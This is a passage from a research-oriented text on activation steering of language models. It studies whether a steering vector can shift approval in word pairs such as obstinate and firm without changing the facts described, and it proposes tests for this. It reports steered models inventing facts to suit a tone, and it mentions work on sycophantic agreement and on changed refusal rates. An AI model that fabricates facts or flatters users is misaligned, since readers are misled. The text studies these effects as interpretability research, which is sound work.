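Here *h* is the hidden state at one token after one layer, *v* is the steering vector, and *α* is the *strength*, a number the researcher chooses. A negative strength reverses the direction of steering.

The invented numbers for the money words illustrate the effect of steering strength. On the coordinates of evaluation, restraint and excess, *stingy* was (−1, 1.6, 1), and the approving terms differed from the disapproving ones by an average of (2, 0, −1). Adding that difference to *stingy* at strength 1 gives (1, 1.6, 0), which has the same evaluation as *thrifty* and no excess. Strength 2 gives (3, 1.6, −1), which is more approving than any of the four terms and not close to any of them. The model may never have had a similar hidden state in training.

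Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how this changes the probabilities of the next word. In their simplified model, steering with strength *α* multiplies each word's probability by exp(*αM*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *M* is the word's average log probability after the examples on the target side minus its average after the examples on the other side. As *α* increases, a word gains probability while its *M* is above the average *M* of all words, weighted by their current probabilities. Words with higher *M* raise that average as they become more likely, and the word starts to lose probability once the average exceeds its own *M*.

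Suppose *obstinate*, *firm* and *heroic* have *M* values of −1, 1 and 3, and the unsteered model strongly prefers *obstinate*:

| Strength | obstinate | firm | heroic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 53% | 43% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 58% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 20% | 80% |

These numbers are also invented, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in eleven real models. As strength increased, most words related to the target concept became more likely and then less likely, while a few kept becoming more likely. So a researcher who tries only a high strength might wrongly conclude that the vector doesn't make *firm* more likely, when the strength is just too high.

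Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. At small strengths, the added error grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples it. At very large strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards impoliteness at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included *disrespectful*, *rude* and *stupid*. They recommend finding the strength at which the text visibly degenerates, then looking below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit.

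Steering strengths from different studies aren't comparable, because some researchers rescale every vector to length 1 and others keep the original lengths.

The researcher also has to choose where to add the vector. Wang and colleagues tried every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and chose layer 11 of 32, with a strength of 1.7, using test sentences that they left out of the evaluation. Choi and Weber steered three of the 80 layers in a larger Llama model, choosing those where a classifier improved fastest at distinguishing joy from anger. Steering a large fraction of the layers always produced incoherent text.

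A researcher can add the vector at only the last token of the prompt, at every token of the prompt, or at each token the model writes. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares these options for a related method that multiplies the hidden state by a matrix instead of adding a vector. It reports how often the steered answer scored higher on the target quality than the unsteered one. Steering all tokens instead of the last one raised the median share by 0.02 to 0.04, and steering at every step of writing instead of once raised it by 0.06. These gains are small, and the effects of steering at every step can accumulate.

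### Wang and colleagues' experiment

Their method, AutoLexSteer, starts from the guessing games described earlier. Each pair has a target word and a source word, which is the one to steer away from. The two words' lists share two or three clues, and each list has four or five of its own. For *guilt* and *shame*, the shared clues included *wrongdoing* and *regret*. *Offense* and *confess* pointed to *guilt*, while *exposed* and *blush* pointed to *shame*.

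GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words. Four filters then reduced these to about 130:

- **Wording.** A program removed pairs in which a clue was one of the two words, a variant of it or a near-synonym. It also removed pairs with vague clues such as *thing*, and pairs whose lists differed in length by more than two tokens.
- **Meaning.** GPT-4o checked, among other things, that the shared clues fitted both words and that the others fitted only one.
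- **Separability.** A simple classifier had to be able to tell from the model's own hidden states which word a list pointed to.
- **Repetition.** Near-duplicate pairs were merged.

The separability filter mattered most. Without it, the average grade on openings that suited the target word fell from 1.28 to 0.84.

The test sentences were openings for the model to complete, 50 of each kind for each of the fifteen target words. For *guilt*, one opening that suited the target was "After admitting what he had done, he could not shake the feeling of". One that suited *shame* was "After the crowd laughed, she felt sudden public". Unrelated openings covered topics such as factory machinery. GPT-4o graded the completions from 0 to 2, and three graduate students graded 200 of them as a check. GPT-4o's grades matched the students' majority 87% of the time on whether a completion had shifted at all.

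For comparison, Wang and colleagues made a simpler vector from the model's *embeddings*, the fixed lists of numbers it looks up for each word before processing context. They subtracted the source word's embedding from the target's, rescaled the result to the length of the clue-list vector, and added it at the same layer.

| Opening | Clue lists, all 15 targets | Embedding difference, all 15 targets | Clue lists, shame to guilt |
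|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the target word | 1.28 | 0.43 | 1.31 |
| Calls for the source word | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Unrelated | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The embedding difference also damaged fluency much more. It raised *perplexity* (how improbable a text is according to a language model) by 1.42 to 2.17, compared with 0.08 to 0.19 for the clue lists. One of its completions described public reserves going to the bank of a river.

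The middle row is the most relevant to Russell's terms, because steering from *obstinate* to *firm* means overriding a word that suits the opening. When the opening already suits *guilt*, little steering is needed.

In the example for *shame*, the model wrote without steering that the woman whom the crowd laughed at felt "shame in front of everyone". With steering, it wrote that she felt "guilt over what she had done", which implies that she did something wrong. The opening doesn't mention any wrongdoing. This counted as a success in an experiment on nouns with different meanings, but it would be a failure for an emotive conjugation, where the facts are supposed to stay the same.

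Wang and colleagues also built vectors to the same target from five source words, for example to *guilt* from *shame*, *regret*, *blame*, *offense* and *culpability*. For the three targets they report, the cosines between these vectors were only about 0.3 to 0.4 (angles of roughly 66 to 73 degrees), so the direction to *guilt* depends heavily on the source word. Averaging the five vectors still raised the grade from 0.66 to 0.79 on openings that called for a source word. The averaged vector scored 0.59 on openings that called for related words not used to build it.

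This gives reason to doubt that one vector will turn *obstinate* into *firm* and *stingy* into *thrifty*, especially since those two pairs don't share a target word. If evaluation is the same in every pair, though, their vectors should agree at least as well as Wang and colleagues' did.

### Why the method rejects synonyms

AutoLexSteer would reject many emotive conjugations before building a vector. One criterion GPT-4o used to select source words was that the source be distinct from the target and not a synonym. Wang and colleagues found that if two words are too close in meaning, their clue lists barely differ.

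*Obstinate* and *pig-headed* would probably fail this test because their descriptions are nearly the same. *Firm* and *obstinate* would be more likely to pass, since they differ in how the person responds to reasons. Russell's joke requires terms that describe the same behaviour, so the method is more likely to exclude a pair the better it fits the joke.

Excluding synonyms makes sense for their purposes, because each list needs clues that fit one word and not the other. If two words had exactly the same descriptive meaning, only evaluative clues could distinguish them, such as *admired* for one and *annoying* for the other. A researcher studying evaluation could use such clues deliberately, but would have to drop the rule against synonyms. Wang and colleagues set a partial precedent when they steered from sycophantic answers to honest ones. They turned off the automatic check for near-synonyms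 among the clues because it was removing useful ones such as *truthful*.

### A proposed procedure for obstinate and firm

The following procedure is a proposal. The researcher would write two sets of clue lists:

| | Clues for *firm* | Clues for *obstinate* |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both sets | decision, refusal, unmoved | decision, refusal, unmoved |
| Ordinary set | backbone, steady, principle, resolve | mule, deaf, wilful, contrary |
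| Evaluative set | admired, praise, respect, credit | annoying, complaint, blame, fault |

The ordinary set, the kind AutoLexSteer would produce, includes the descriptive difference, since *deaf* suggests someone who won't listen. The evaluative set is meant to leave that out, though a model may still infer from *blame* that the refusal was unreasonable. If the two sets give similar vectors, either the ordinary set conveys mostly evaluation or the evaluative set still conveys the descriptive difference, and the test sentences would have to show which.

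She should also check that the model predicts the intended words. The evaluative clues might lead it to *resolute* and *stubborn* instead, which would be acceptable for a vector of approval but not for one meant to steer the model to *firm*.

Wang and colleagues used one kind of opening to call for the source word. Here it would be better to use two, because *obstinate* may be the natural word either for what the doctor did or for who is talking about her:

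- **The speaker calls for it:** "The patient she had refused three times complained that the doctor was"
- **The facts call for it:** "She would not even look at the laboratory report, and her friends admitted that she was"

A vector that carries only approval can reasonably change the word in the first case to *firm*, since a different attitude would justify a different word. In the second case, *firm* doesn't fit the facts. If the model writes it anyway, the rest of the completion will show whether it leaves the mismatch unexplained or invents a fact to explain it, such as that the report belonged to somebody else.

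Other openings would already suit *firm*, and some would be unrelated to character. A few should be about mattresses or law offices, to detect a vector that just makes the word *firm* more likely in any sense.

A researcher would need at least two controls. The simpler is a set of random vectors with the same length as the steering vector, added at the same layer and tokens. If these turn *obstinate* into *firm* about as often as the steering vector does, the change comes from disturbing the model, not from the vector's direction. However, a random direction is unlikely to have much to do with character, so outperforming it is only weak evidence for the steering vector.

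A harder test uses a vector for description alone, which a researcher could build from plain sentences about people who read a report before refusing and people who refused without reading it. If adding this vector also changes *obstinate* to *firm*, a switch between the two words is not by itself evidence that approval has changed. This control won't be perfectly neutral, because readers approve of people who read reports. The researcher could make another control from the crossed set proposed earlier, by adding *firm* and *obstinate* and subtracting *flexible* and *fickle*. That vector should make a character more resistant to changing her mind without making her more or less admirable.

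The researcher should report the results at every steering strength. She should also apply the vector in reverse, from *firm* to *obstinate*, because the two directions may not work equally well.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose an unsteered model writes: "The doctor was obstinate. She refused for the third time and went back to her patients." Steering towards *firm* could have four results, which can also occur together:

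| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the approval changes | The doctor was firm. She refused for the third time and went back to her patients. |
| The conduct changes too | The doctor was firm. She read the new report, explained why it changed nothing, and refused. |
| The whole text turns pleasant | The doctor was delighted. It was a lovely morning and the whole ward was smiling. |
| The text breaks down | The doctor was firm strong firm firm and strong. |

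Only the first is the result the method is meant to produce. Counting how often *firm* appears would score the second as high as the first, and might score the last highest.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists some possible reasons for the other three. The vector may be entangled with other features, so adding it changes them too. It may push hidden states outside their usual range. The strength it needs may also vary between prompts, so a single setting is too weak for some and too strong for others.

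None of the experiments below used Russell's terms. They measured how common each problem is in similar work, and the rates may differ for his terms.

### When the conduct changes too

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models as the models summarized news articles, scientific papers and chat messages. A summary has a source text, so readers can check whether steering changed the facts. The researchers built a sentiment vector from 100 pairs of texts written to differ mainly in sentiment, and applied it at strengths from −5 to 5.

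Steering changed sentiment as intended. In the smallest Llama model, the average score on news articles rose from −0.08 with a neutral prompt to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. But at high strengths the models sometimes invented facts to suit the tone, adding good events under positive steering and bad details under negative steering. Steering for sentiment caused this much more than steering for readability, presumably because a simpler sentence can report the same event, while a happier one often needs a happier event. Approval may be somewhere in between, because *firm* can replace *obstinate* without a new event, but a model that goes on to justify the word will need some facts.

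Results were better at moderate strengths. For sentiment steering in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, similarity to human-written summaries was stable at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. *MetaSteer* (2026) also reports that steered answers changed in wording, tone and organization but generally kept to the broad aim of the instruction. Neither finding rules out small changes of fact, such as an invented apology in a summary that keeps most of its words. Braun and colleagues warn that their automatic measures may miss subtle inventions.

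They also compared steering with asking for a more optimistic summary. In the smallest Llama model, the request raised sentiment to 0.27, slightly more than steering at strength 1, with almost no loss of quality. Combining the two allowed a lower strength. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google, a strength of 0.5 with a suitable prompt had about the same effect as a strength of 1.5 without one. The combination is useful for somebody who only wants kinder prose, but less so for studying what the vector represents, because the prompt produces part of the effect.

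### When the whole text changes tone

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, built a vector from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt was about getting into a dream PhD program and the second was about receiving an email from it. He added the vector to 50 neutral prompts, including one about borrowing a library book, in three small models. At a strength of 10, between 92% and 100% of the prompts shifted towards a positive response, and at −10, between 70% and 84% shifted the other way.

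A vector for good news can make a model respond warmly to a library visit, and a vector for approval might do the same if it contains some pleasantness. However, the measure only compared the probabilities of positive next words, such as *congratulations* and *wonderful*, with those of negative ones, such as *okay*, *noted* and *sorry*. Several of the words counted as negative are just flat, so some of the negative shifts may have been a loss of warmth.

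A separate vector built from bad news worked much worse, having a weak effect in the two Qwen models and pushing the Llama model strongly in the wrong direction. Venkatesh also replaced hidden states one layer at a time to see where good and bad news most influenced the response. The influence of good news peaked 53% to 66% of the way through the models, and that of bad news peaked at 14% to 27%. He suggests that words like *rejected* are easy to recognise early, while good news takes more context. If approval and disapproval differ in the same way, the best layer for steering towards *firm* may be a poor one for steering towards *obstinate*, and subtracting the same vector may not be a fair test of steering in the opposite direction.

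*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering models along pleasantness or intensity also changed how often they refused requests and agreed with a user's opinion. Greater intensity made them refuse less and agree more, while the effects of pleasantness were less consistent. *Pig-headed* is more intense than *firm*, so steering from *pig-headed* to *firm* could make a model less agreeable by lowering intensity, regardless of any change in approval.

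### When the text breaks down

Choi and Weber asked a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters to write one sentence, and steered it towards either joy or anger. Three people who didn't know which was which rated 80 of the results from 1 to 10:

| Steered towards | Pleasantness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

At the same steering strength, the joyful sentences were mostly fluent, but the angry ones were close to gibberish, and about 40% of their recognisable words were expletives. Choi and Weber suggest that the model's hidden states had become unlike those it normally produces, perhaps because its later training had discouraged angry language. Steering through a neutral state first did not make the angry sentences more coherent.

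Braun and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards toxicity. It produced almost no toxic text until the steering strength reached 2, and by then the quality of its summaries had collapsed. Steering towards *obstinate* may not cause this problem, since the word is polite by comparison, but the risk is greater with *pig-headed fool*.

How often text breaks down also depends on the method. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a combination of settings as degenerate if its answers were on average more than twice as long as usual, since broken text tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space. By that measure, 58% of combinations were degenerate when they added the average hidden state for a concept, 30% when they first subtracted the average for random sentences, and 13% when they used the gentler form of their matrix method. These are percentages of settings rather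 than answers, and they include settings that nobody would choose in practice. Neither of the added vectors was a difference between two opposite poles, as the vector from *obstinate* to *firm* would be, but the comparison suggests that subtracting what texts have in common makes steering less likely to break the text.

Vectors can also fail outside the conditions researchers made them in. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors made from prompts designed to bring out a style. Their effects dropped significantly when the models wrote summaries and emails instead, and using several vectors at once made the text less coherent. A vector that turns *obstinate* into *firm* at the end of a one-line opening may therefore do little in a reference letter.

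### Changes that fluency scores miss

Steering can have unintended effects on text that remains fluent. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models with vectors for eleven kinds of behaviour, such as seeking wealth or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on 15 properties, including formality, ambiguity, use of evidence and evaluative language. The researchers kept only properties on which the scoring model's ratings agreed reasonably well with a person's.

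Across three models, 11 behaviours and 15 properties, 424 of the 495 comparisons between steered and unsteered text (86%) showed a statistically significant difference. With up to 1,000 questions per behaviour, even small differences can be significant, but some changes were very consistent. Ambiguity increased in 94% of the comparisons, contradiction in 91% and metaphor in 76%. Evaluative language also changed, though not always in the same direction. So steering can change how much evaluative language a text contains even when the vector is meant to change something else.

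Perplexity would not have revealed this, since its correlation with any property never exceeded 0.38. The increase in contradiction is particularly relevant to the doctor. A steered model might call her firm in one sentence and say in the next that she never listens to anyone. This would look like a failure to change the description, when it is a general side effect of steering. The controls with random vectors and description vectors would help distinguish the two.

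Adarsh and colleagues also tried to undo the changes by adding a second vector for the affected property. They did this for six properties, in texts where steering had moved the score from one end of the scale to the other. The correction restored the original score in 78% of cases overall and in 93% of cases for evaluative language. In about 93% of the successful cases, the model still preferred the answer that the first vector had steered it towards. The researchers read 484 of the corrected texts themselves and found no obvious defects in 74% of them. The most common problem in the rest was repetition.

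If a researcher's vector for *firm* also made the prose more formal, she could use the same technique and subtract some of a formality vector. Correcting for a change in the doctor's conduct would be harder, because she would need a vector for how people respond to reasons, and that vector would probably carry some approval too. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead looks for several component vectors to replace a single difference between averages. In a test on medical questions, the single difference produced a wide scatter of concepts, while each component produced a more distinct group. The paper evaluates the components by their effects on the model's output, not by whether they are perpendicular. By that standard, a component for approval would have to change *obstinate* to *firm* while the doctor still left the laboratory report unread.

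## Testing whether the description stayed fixed

Suppose a researcher adds her vector and the model writes *firm* where it used to write *obstinate*. Only the approval may have changed, or the model may now be describing a different person, one who listens to reasons and has good ones. Counting the word *firm* can't distinguish these cases, and the grades and fluency scores that Wang and colleagues used can't either, since a fluent description of a different person could do well on both. The checks below are a proposal. Recent studies have tried several of them separately, but nobody seems to have published them as a set for trait words.

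### The committee story

The checks need a text whose facts are easy to list. Here is one, for the model to continue:

> A village committee needed the votes of all seven members to sell the old playing field. On 3 March, six members voted to sell and Nora voted against. On 17 March, the treasurer brought a new valuation, a third higher than the first, and Nora voted against again. On 28 April, she voted against for the third time. Throughout, Nora was

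The story leaves out why Nora objected and whether she read the valuation, so both *firm* and *obstinate* fit. The narrator is unidentified because if the treasurer called her *obstinate*, a switch to *firm* would mean he had changed his mind about her, which would be a new fact in the story.

Suppose the unsteered model continues with "obstinate, and the sale fell through." With steering, it might write "firm, and the sale fell through." It might also write "firm. She had read the valuation line by line and found that it ignored the cost of moving the drains." In this last continuation, Nora has examined the evidence and has an answer to it, so even the treasurer might call her firm. The researcher should collect a few hundred continuations with and without the vector, at several strengths, and count how often each kind occurs.

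### Questions about the facts

She can start by asking the same questions about the steered and unsteered versions:

| Question | Answer from the opening | What a different answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone offer new evidence? | Yes, a valuation | Steering changed the events |
| Did Nora consider it? | Not stated | Steering filled a gap in the story |
| How long did her refusal last? | Eight weeks | Steering changed her persistence |
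| How many members did the committee have? | Seven | General damage |

The second question matters most, because a change from "not stated" to "yes" turns an obstinate Nora into a firm one without contradicting the opening. The last question has nothing to do with Nora's character, so if its answer changes as often as the others, the vector is probably harming the model's grasp of the story in general. Such harm can be large. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that, compared with simple prompting, steering lowered accuracy on questions with known answers by 19.9 percentage points in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and by 13.5 in one with 70 billion.

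Switching the vector off before asking isn't enough, because the effects of steering can persist in the model's *cache*, where it stores intermediate results for every token and reuses them later. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* demonstrates this with seven models that visited two made-up zones. The researchers added a pleasant or unpleasant vector while a model processed the passages about one zone, switched it off, and asked which zone the model would continue in. Even in a version where the passages were identical in every condition, five of the seven models leaned towards the zone with pleasant steering and away from the one with unpleasant steering.

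A model that has just written about Nora under steering could likewise answer partly from leftover effects of the steering. To test the text alone, the researcher should give the model that text with an empty cache and no steering. She can then ask the same questions using the original cache, and any difference between the two sets of answers comes from what steering left in the cache.

In the same experiment, the researchers checked content by asking the models to reproduce word for word the first passage about a zone. As steering grew stronger, accuracy stayed high in most models but fell substantially in two. This is encouraging for Nora's story, though a model could reproduce every word of it and still have come to assume that she read the valuation.

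To detect that assumption, the researcher can leave the story unsteered, end it with the original continuation, and apply the vector only while the model answers questions. The text is then the same in both conditions, so any change in the answers must come from the vector. In a small precedent, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered a Qwen model towards the role of a sceptic or a judge, to make it less inclined to agree with users, and then tested it on 16 true and false factual claims. The model answered all 16 correctly, as it had without steering. But even a model that gets 17% of such claims wrong has about a 5% chance of answering all 16 correctly, so the researcher would want many more questions.

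Steering can also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) addressed this problem in a study of sycophancy, where a real change in the model's opinions can look the same as a habit of answering "Agree". It repeated the test with the answer options in the opposite order, with steering on only the prompt or only the answer, and with random vectors of the same strength. For Nora, half the questions should have the opposite wording, such as "Did Nora leave the valuation unread?", because a yes to both versions gives the researcher no information about Nora.

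### Rating description and approval separately

Factual questions can only reveal changes the researcher thought to ask about. People who read the whole continuation may notice others, such as a new hint that Nora enjoys the attention. These readers shouldn't know whether steering produced the text. Each should read only one version, since anyone who saw both could guess the purpose.

One group could rate the description by answering questions about conduct, such as how likely Nora is to change her vote if someone gives her a good reason and how hard the others pressed her. Another group could rate how much they admire her. Separate groups help because people who have just said they admire Nora may feel they should describe her kindly too. Admiration could still affect the first group's answers, since Leising and colleagues found that liking a person raises ratings on favourable words.

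The word *firm* will itself affect the description ratings, whichever vector is used, because it suggests that Nora would listen to a good reason. The researcher can measure this effect by changing *obstinate* to *firm* by hand in the unsteered continuations and having people rate the result. If the steered texts shift the description ratings by more than the hand-edited ones do, the rest of the text has probably changed as well. The researcher can confirm this by covering the trait word in both the steered and unsteered versions and asking new raters about what remains.

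Raters should also judge how emotionally intense each passage is. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reports that steering towards pleasantness raised intensity by 0.49 on a five-point scale, and steering towards unpleasantness raised it by 0.22. An apparent change in approval could therefore be partly a change in intensity.

Side effects may also run in only one direction. When Braun and colleagues steered a Qwen model towards toxic language, its summaries became more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment didn't make them noticeably more toxic. Similarly, a vector that makes Nora ignore evidence will almost certainly make readers admire her less, while a vector for disapproval might not change her conduct. Testing this requires both ratings for both vectors.

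Some continuations will go off topic. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered text averaged 44.0 for topical relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompting. Raters can't judge Nora's conduct from a passage about the weather, so they need a "can't tell" option. The researcher should report how often raters choose it rather than drop those texts, which would make steering look more precise than it is.

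### Pairs the vector has not seen

A vector built from *firm* and *obstinate* may do well on Nora's story because of something specific to those two words. The researcher should therefore build a second vector from other pairs, such as ones about money and courage, and test it on the story. She should also leave out close relatives such as *resolute* and *stubborn*, or the test pair will not really be new.

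An average over the new pairs can hide failures. If 14 of 20 pairs move towards approval by 1 unit and the other 6 move away by half a unit, the average is 0.55, but the vector has the wrong effect on 30% of the pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports this share alongside the average effect, and this test should report both figures for the approval ratings and for the answers about facts.

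Whether the description stays fixed can also be tested on new kinds of text. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, not all the style vectors had weaker effects when models wrote summaries and emails instead. The effect of the vector for writing like a tweet became considerably stronger. A strength that changes one word in Nora's story could therefore be too weak for a reference letter about her, or so strong that it changes the facts of her career.

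The results also apply only to the method that produced the vector. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared several methods of steering models away from the same kind of fabrication. In Llama-3.1-8B, a method based on principal components also reduced a second kind of fabrication, while one based on average differences made it worse. If the researcher switches her source material from word pairs to stories, she should repeat the checks.

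### Thrifty and generous together

Peabody's crossed set gives a quick test that needs no story. The researcher takes a sentence that all four words can complete, such as "When it comes to money, my neighbour is", and records the logarithm of each word's probability before and after steering. The vector should raise *thrifty* relative to *stingy* and *generous* relative to *extravagant*. It should not raise the two words for saving relative to the two for spending:

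saving over spending = ½ [(thrifty + stingy) − (generous + extravagant)]

Each word here stands for the change in its log probability. These invented results for two vectors show why the third comparison is necessary:

| Change in log probability | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| thrifty | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| stingy | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| generous | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| extravagant | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| **thrifty over stingy** | +1.6 | +1.2 |
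| **generous over extravagant** | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| **saving over spending** | 0 | +1.4 |

Both vectors favour the approving word in each pair by similar amounts. But vector B also makes words for saving about four times as likely relative to words for spending, since exp(1.4) is about 4. So it makes the model describe the neighbour as more careful with money as well as more admirable.

Even vector A might be reducing excess as well as raising approval, since a crossed set can't separate the two. The factual questions, such as whether the neighbour's guests went hungry, can help tell them apart.

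### How small a change counts as none

Steering will nearly always change the description ratings a little, if only by chance. The researcher needs to decide beforehand how much change she will accept, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a limit that her vector meets.

The researcher could set a sensible limit on how much the description of Nora may change by using two stories written by hand, one in which Nora studies the valuation and one in which she refuses to look at it. If people rated her readiness to respond to a good reason 3 points higher in the first story, on a seven-point scale, the researcher might accept a tenth of that difference, 0.3 points in either direction. The description would then count as unchanged only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in rating lay between −0.3 and 0.3.

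This rule differs from the usual test of statistical significance. A change of 0.2 with an interval from 0.12 to 0.28 is statistically significant but small enough to count as no change. A change of 0.1 with an interval from −0.5 to 0.7 isn't significant, but the result is undecided because the true change could be more than twice the limit. Small studies will mostly give undecided results. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, then 20 ratings of each version give an interval of about 0.74 points either side of the estimate. Reducing that to 0.15 takes about 500 ratings of each.

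Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) followed this practice in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, a study of how models reach moral and other verdicts. Before seeing any results, they decided to count a ratio as showing no meaningful difference if its whole interval fell between 0.8 and 1.25. These limits are equally far from 1 in proportion, since 0.8 is 1 divided by 1.25. The same range is commonly used to test whether two averages are equivalent, and it appears in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

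### Moral and other verdicts in 14 models

Their pairs are also a good example of how to write test material. Each consists of two short phrases, one better and one worse, which differ by one to three tokens:

| What differs | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | comforting or mocking a crying child | 80 |
| Prudence | inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | greeting or avoiding the host at a party | 22 |
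| Taste | trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| No conduct | the harvest after steady rain or severe drought | 40 |

Five people rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing what each was meant to test or that the pairs fell into groups. For each pair, they said which version was better, how much worse the other was, whether the comparison involved judging anyone's conduct, and how much each of the five standards accounted for the difference. Liga and colleagues kept the 227 pairs for which at least four of the five raters chose the intended better version and saw the intended kind of difference, and for which the moral ratings were suitably high or low.

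The raters agreed almost perfectly about which version was better (0.977 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but much less about how much worse the other was (0.335). Ratings of how much people admire Nora will probably vary just as widely, so five raters would be too few. Language models would not be a safe substitute for human raters. Three of them passed a test of agreement with the human raters, but as a group they would have kept 14 of the 15 pairs that people rejected.

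The researchers put every phrase into the same sentence frames. One frame began with two unrelated examples, a sunny day that is good and a flat tire that is bad, and ended with the phrase followed by "is morally". Another was identical but stopped at "is". Each phrase's score was the total probability the model gave to 14 positive next words, such as *right* and *good*, minus the total for 14 negative ones. The two versions in each pair had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could compare them position by position.

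The shared frames revealed a flaw in earlier material, where moral phrases had ended with "is morally" and neutral ones with endings such as "is typically". Features of the hidden states that seemed to respond to moral content turned out to respond mostly to the word *morally*. In the shared frames, a phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" activated them at 70% to 99% of the level for a moral phrase. An evaluative direction derived from trait words could likewise reflect the surrounding words if, say, the sentences for approving terms contained *friend* or *colleague* more often.

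The study's main question was whether models have separate components for moral judgment. It focused on *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers tested 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they had already used a different set of pairs to identify ten heads that seemed to matter for moral verdicts. For each new pair, they ran the model on the worse version, replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, and measured how much the verdict changed. They repeated this for every head to calculate each one's share of the total effect.

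The ten heads had about the same share for moral pairs as for pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. The ratio was 1.00 with the word *morally* (interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96), both within the limits. Disabling the heads removed about a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better version in moral pairs, and at least as large a fraction in the other pairs. Disabling ten random heads removed about 1%. So the models use largely the same components to judge cruelty to a child and rudeness to a host.

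These heads mattered somewhat less for pairs about things, such as the harvest. To find out why, Liga and colleagues wrote 66 more pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Language models checked these pairs instead of the five people, and 58 passed. Without the word *morally*, the heads had the same share for these pairs as for pairs about conduct (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.09). With it, their share was 11% larger for conduct.

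The researchers also steered the models, using the average difference in hidden states between the acceptable and unacceptable versions of half the conduct pairs. They added this direction at the last token of the other half and of the pairs about things. When they added it three-quarters of the way through the layers, it raised verdicts of every kind in all 14 models, usually by 70% to 150% of the original gap between the better and worse versions. The directions they calculated from moral pairs alone and from other conduct pairs alone were also similar, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94.

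### What this means for a direction from trait words

These results partly support the idea that evaluation is the same in every pair. *Stingy* criticizes how someone treats other people, and *obstinate* criticizes how someone responds to reasons. If a model uses one direction for both kinds of evaluation, a vector from the money words has a good chance of working on Nora.

They also suggest that, if winning a raffle and comforting a child engage the same heads, a vector derived from trait words may represent good things in general, including good luck. Steering with it could then make the sale fall through to everyone's delight, or give Nora a prize for her roses. A crossed test would help here too, comparing someone who loses a raffle honestly with someone who wins by cheating. A vector for approval should score the honest loser higher, while a vector for good fortune should score the cheat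 higher. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

The study can't show whether approval can change while the description stays the same, because its pairs deliberately describe different acts, such as mocking a crying child and comforting one. Averaging over many pairs largely cancels out the particular facts, but it doesn't show that approval would be separable from description for two words that are supposed to share a description.

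The steering experiment comes closer, because the phrase stayed the same while the verdict changed. The added direction made the models judge both mocking the child and comforting him more favourably. But the researchers measured only the evaluative next words. They didn't ask a steered model whether the child was still being mocked or was now being gently teased. Nora's factual questions are designed to test this.

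Liga and colleagues also found that the ten heads mattered less consistently when the models chose between two versions labelled A and B, with no evaluative words in the prompt or the answer. In this setup, disabling the ten heads had a larger effect than disabling any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs, and in seven for the other conduct pairs. So a vector that makes a model call Nora *firm* won't necessarily make it choose her to chair the committee, and both effects are worth testing.

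### When the disputed content is "without good reason"

Suppose Nora's story passes every factual check. In both versions, the treasurer offered a valuation, Nora read it, and she refused for eight weeks. A critic can still say that the description changed, because an obstinate person holds out *without good reason* and a firm one has good reasons. But whether her reasons were good is not a question of fact that can be settled from the text. This objection to the test repeats the dispute over "too much".

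Good reasons depend on ordinary facts, which is part of the reply. If Nora objects because the village children have nowhere else to play, the researcher can ask whether there is another field, whether the buyer promised to keep a pitch, and whether the higher valuation affects where children play. If steering made Nora's reasons look better by adding or removing such facts, the researcher should be able to tell from the answers.

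Steering might instead leave all those facts unchanged but alter how the model weighs them. The researcher can't detect this with factual questions, but can by asking about somebody else. As with the doctor and the antibiotics, reasons that are good for Nora are good for anyone in her position, but admiration for her needn't extend to anyone else. The researcher could ask, "Nora moves away. Omar takes her seat, with the same papers and the same concern for the children. How should he vote?" If steering raises admiration for Nora but doesn't change the advice to Omar, it has probably changed only the model's approval of her. If the advice shifts towards voting against the sale, steering has also changed the model's judgment of her reasons.

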